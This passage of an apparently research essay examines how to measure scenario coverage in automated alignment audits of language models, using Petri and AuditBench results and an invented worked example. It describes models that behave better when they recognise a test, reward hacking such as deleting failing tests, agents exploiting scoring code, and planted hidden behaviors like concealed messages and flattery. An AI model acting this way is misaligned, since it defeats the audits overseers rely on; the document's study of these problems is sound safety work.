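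A possible remedy is to adapt checked coverage, which counts a line of code only if a test checks its effect. An auditor could prepare transcripts with known misconduct for each category of scenario, and count a tested category as covered only if the judge detects the misconduct in most of that category's transcripts. If an audit tests 30 of 40 categories but the judge passes this check in only 20 of those, coverage is 50% rather than 75%. The prepared misconduct would have to be as subtle as real misconduct, which is hard to guarantee.

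### Auditors that aim for the number

Tools that generate code tests to raise coverage often write short, shallow tests that detect fewer faults than random ones. An auditing agent told to fill every cell of a grid could make the same mistake by holding one brief conversation per cell and stopping as soon as the topic comes up. Because the auditor also simulates the environment, it could make each cell easier to fill.

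Developers could also make a coverage figure less informative by training a model on a published list of scenarios. An audit based on that list will then show full coverage and few problems, however the model behaves elsewhere. Correcting a faulty line of code usually fixes it for every input that runs the line, but training on a scenario may change the model's behavior only in similar scenarios. Auditors therefore have good reason to keep some scenarios secret.

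For code, coverage worked better as a filter than as a goal. An auditor could likewise generate many seeds without considering coverage, then use coverage to choose which ones to run.

### Targets that notice the test

Unlike an ordinary program, a language model may behave better because someone is testing it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognizes a test and may change its behavior as a result. A scenario that the target recognizes as a test shows how it behaves in tests, so it shouldn't count as coverage of real use.

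Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of clues that can make a target in Petri aware that it is being tested. Some come from careless simulation, such as a tool whose outputs contradict each other, and an auditor can remove them. Others come from the scenario itself, for example when the target has unusual authority or access to secrets, and removing those would defeat the purpose of the seed. Petri 2.0 added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions for realism and triggers a rewrite if the action seems implausible. The classifier and rewritten seeds together reduced awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, counting only cases in which the target said it was being tested.

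Lim and Neo's method reduces the problem by continuing real sessions. They had a judge compare audits with real sessions and pick the more realistic one. It picked the continued sessions 42% of the time, the original sessions they came from 43% of the time, and ordinary Petri audits on the same seeds 29% of the time. Across 900 continued sessions, no target stated outright that it was in a test, and five seemed unsure. A target can also notice a test without mentioning it, and these figures don't measure that.

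A newer model can look safer than it is if it suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did much better than earlier models in their replays. They think this may be partly because it more often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, which generally led models not to attack. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it was too aware that it was in a simulation for them to trust the results.

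It can also make a model look worse. In one of Slocum and colleagues' environments, some agents found the code that scored them and concluded that asking other agents for help would raise their score. Asking for help was the misconduct the test was meant to measure, so the researchers excluded those runs.

Auditors can reasonably exclude runs in which the target noticed the test, as the Beam report also does, but this can leave gaps. If a target recognizes all 20 runs of one scenario as tests, the audit has no usable evidence about that scenario and covers 15 of the 16. The scenarios with the most obvious temptations may be the easiest to recognize, so auditors should calculate coverage after the exclusions and list what the exclusions removed.

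### No fixed list to divide by

Two testers who measure the same program with the same tool will use the same denominator, even if dead code distorts it. A language model has no fixed list of the situations it might face, so two auditors can each report 90% coverage of the same model using lists that have very little in common.

Publishing the list lets readers interpret the figures, and choosing it before the audit prevents an auditor from dropping untested entries afterward. Neither step shows that the list is complete. As with code, an incomplete list is less of a problem when an auditor compares two sets of seeds against the same list.

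### Equal coverage, different findings

The Petri experiments by Slater and colleagues show that audits can differ even when they share a seed. For each behavior, the auditor received the same seed text and a limit of 60 turns, whether it had a codebase, benchmark transcripts or nothing extra to consult. Any coverage measure based on seeds would give all three conditions the same score.

The table shows average scores for reward hacking, from 1 to 10, with 20 runs in each cell except the bottom right one, which has 18.

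| Auditor and target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

When Grok 4.5 was both auditor and target, the same seed produced an average score of 1.3 with the codebase and 9.1 with the transcripts. The choice of auditor also mattered. With no extra material, Grok 4.5 as a target scored 4.8 when it was also the auditor and 1.7 when GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor.

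The transcripts probably caused little of the increase, since most of it also appeared in another 20 runs per pair in which the auditor was given only the abstract of the benchmark's paper. The abstract mentions an agent that deletes failing tests instead of fixing the bug, which may have given the auditor an idea for a more tempting scenario.

The effect isn't general. Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect of either resource on sycophancy (p = 0.095) or on harmful compliance (p = 0.055), in which the target carries out harmful instructions hidden among ordinary tasks. These null results are fairly weak, especially for harmful compliance, where OpenAI's safety filters blocked many of GPT-5.6 Sol's audits and left only two pairs to analyze. With five reward-hacking seeds that another team had written, the codebase still lowered scores in three of the four pairs, but the transcripts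 no longer raised them.

These results are strong evidence against measuring coverage by counting seeds, but they don't rule out a measure based on transcripts. The auditor may have turned the same seed into quite different situations, and a good measure would reflect the difference. Slater and colleagues did not calculate coverage, but they have released their data, so anyone proposing a measure could check whether it distinguishes the conditions. That would be an easy first test, though it concerns how severely the target misbehaved, not how many kinds of misconduct the audits found.

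### Models with planted behaviors

A fuller test needs targets whose misconduct is known in advance, just as studies of code coverage need programs with known faults. AuditBench, the benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, provides 56 such targets, all versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering the user, are easy to run into. Others depend on the situation. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when its task appears to be writing training data.

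Each behavior appears in four models. The researchers planted it with either example conversations or invented documents that describe the model as behaving that way, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The investigator agent made 16 attempts per model with each of 13 sets of tools.

The training method had a large effect on the agent's success rate. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, it succeeded in 22.2%.

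The best tools used a second model to write many varied prompts at once. With the best one, the agent found the behavior in 58.0% of attempts, compared with 35.5% for ordinary chat. This doesn't establish that wide coverage finds more misconduct, because the number of prompts rose along with their variety. Each use of the tool sent the target 20 or 100 prompts. Nobody measured the variety, and the benefit nearly disappeared on the hardest group of models.

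Success also depends on how well a tool is built. One of the original tools added a pattern associated with honesty to the target's activations, and the agent did worse with it than without it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a better version found 83% to 91% of the behaviors in the models trained on documents, compared with 35% to 39% for the original. An experiment on coverage would therefore have to use the same tools throughout.

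### An experiment on coverage

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether audits with higher scenario coverage find more planted behaviors. The closest studies are by Ren and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, who examined neuron coverage in language models. Researchers could run the missing test on AuditBench's models as follows.

1. Choose a coverage measure and, if it needs one, write the full list of units before running anything.
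2. Have people who don't know the planted behaviors write a large pool of seeds.
3. Draw many seed sets of the same size from the pool, some spread across the list and others concentrated in a few parts of it.
4. Run every set on every model with the same auditor, judge and limit on turns.
5. Measure coverage from the transcripts, counting only situations that the target actually faced.
6. Have an investigator that doesn't know which seed set it is reading guess each model's behavior from the transcripts.
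7. Compare the seed sets' coverage with the number of behaviors they revealed.

Lim and Neo's choice of coding sessions illustrates the third step. A random draw of 100 sessions from their pool would have included about 31 from a single software project. They instead took at most four from each project and got 100 sessions from 41 projects. The two samples would be the same size but cover different numbers of projects.

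Drawing the sets at random from one pool matters because people who write varied seeds may also write better ones. The experiment also needs models with no planted behavior, to measure the investigator's false positive rate. AuditBench gives the investigator ten guesses and doesn't penalize wrong ones, so an investigator that guessed every plausible behavior for every model would score well.

The number of conversations seems manageable. Running 24 sets of 40 seeds on 14 models, one model for each behavior, takes 13,440 conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri about 318 times on each of 56 models, or roughly 17,800 conversations in total.

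### Working through the results

The following invented figures are for six seed sets, each with 40 conversations per model. Coverage is the share of 100 pairs of circumstances, such as a deadline combined with no oversight, that the targets faced. The 14 planted behaviors form two random groups of seven.

| Seed set | Coverage | Found in group 1 | Found in group 2 | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
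| A | 20% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 52% | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| C | 55% | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 58% | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| E | 61% | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| F | 66% | 5 | 6 | 11 |

We can start with the ordinary correlation between coverage x and the total found y, where x̄ and ȳ are their averages:

```
r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / sqrt( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )
  = 243 / sqrt(1,346 × 50.8)
  = 0.93
```

All the sets have the same budget, so the number of conversations can't explain the correlation. But much of it comes from set A, which has very low coverage and found almost nothing. Without set A, the correlation is 0.56. Coverage separates a very narrow audit from the rest but is less useful for choosing among the others. Similarly, code coverage is better at separating poor test suites from decent ones than decent ones from excellent ones.

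Rank agreement measures how well coverage orders the sets by behaviors found. The ranks by coverage and by behaviors found differ by 2 for sets B and E, by 1 for C and D, and by 0 for A and F. The squared differences add up to 10, so the agreement is 1 − 60/210 = 0.71. Six sets are too few for this figure to be reliable, because two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 7% of the time.

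Split-half concordance measures how consistently the behaviors rank the sets. Set B comes first in group 1 but fifth in group 2, and the concordance between the two rankings is only 0.14. The coverage ranking has a concordance of 0.43 with the ranking from group 1 and 0.71 with the ranking from group 2, for an average of 0.57. In this example, coverage would predict which sets do well on unseen behaviors much better than results on seven known behaviors would, as it did for fuzzers on FuzzBench. A real analysis would average over all 1,716 ways of dividing 14 behaviors into two groups of seven.

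The concordance of coverage would be 1 by definition if the researchers calculated it from the seeds, because every model gets the same seeds. Calculating it from the transcripts, separately for the models in each group, would show whether the measure is stable from one target to another.

They should also repeat the analysis for each auditor separately. A stronger auditor might reach more situations and also be better at drawing out misconduct, which would produce a correlation in the pooled data even if coverage had no effect. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) takes this precaution for code by analyzing the pooled test suites and then the differences between the models that wrote them. It also checks how well suite size alone predicts the results.

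A new measure should also have to beat simpler ones, such as a count of topics.

Testing coverage as guidance takes a different experiment. As with fuzzers, it compares an auditing agent with and without coverage feedback on the same computing budget. In a demanding baseline from Slocum and colleagues, a reviewer agent read each wave of audits and suggested ideas for the next. For the rarest of the four behaviors, this cut the computing needed for an 80% chance of success by a factor of 2.2, without any measure of coverage. Coverage feedback would be worth adding only if it improved on that.

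### What planted behaviors can't settle

Fourteen behaviors are too few for precise rankings. Suppose one seed set has a 60% chance of finding any given behavior and another has a 50% chance. With 14 independent behaviors, the better set finds more of them in only about 63% of comparisons, and the worse set finds more in about 23%. Using all 56 models helps less than testing 56 different behaviors would, because the models contain four versions of each of the 14.

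Planted behaviors may also differ from natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training on one narrow behavior changes a small, recognizable part of the model, which may make that behavior easier to find than misconduct that develops gradually during ordinary training. People also chose the 14 behaviors, so these may resemble the scenarios people think of when they write seeds. This would make scenario coverage look more useful than it is, because the worst failures may be ones nobody thought of.

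Adding natural behaviors would help with this. Kane and colleagues studied two that other researchers had found in public models. Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress, but only after several turns of conversation. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't, and finding prompts that make it do so took a large automated search. The four behaviors from the Hugging Face incident could also be used, as long as the people who write the seeds haven't read about it. A measure that predicted these discoveries as well as the planted ones would deserve more trust. There are still only a few such cases, and researchers know about them because some earlier search succeeded, so the cases probably underrepresent behaviors that are very hard to find.

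Evaluation awareness also limits the experiment. Llama 3.3 70B, released in 2024, probably recognizes tests less often than the newest models do. Higher coverage might therefore reveal more misconduct in AuditBench's models but not in a target that behaves well whenever it suspects an audit. Researchers could partly test this by training some of the models to hide their planted behavior whenever they recognize a test, then measuring whether coverage still predicts what the audits find.
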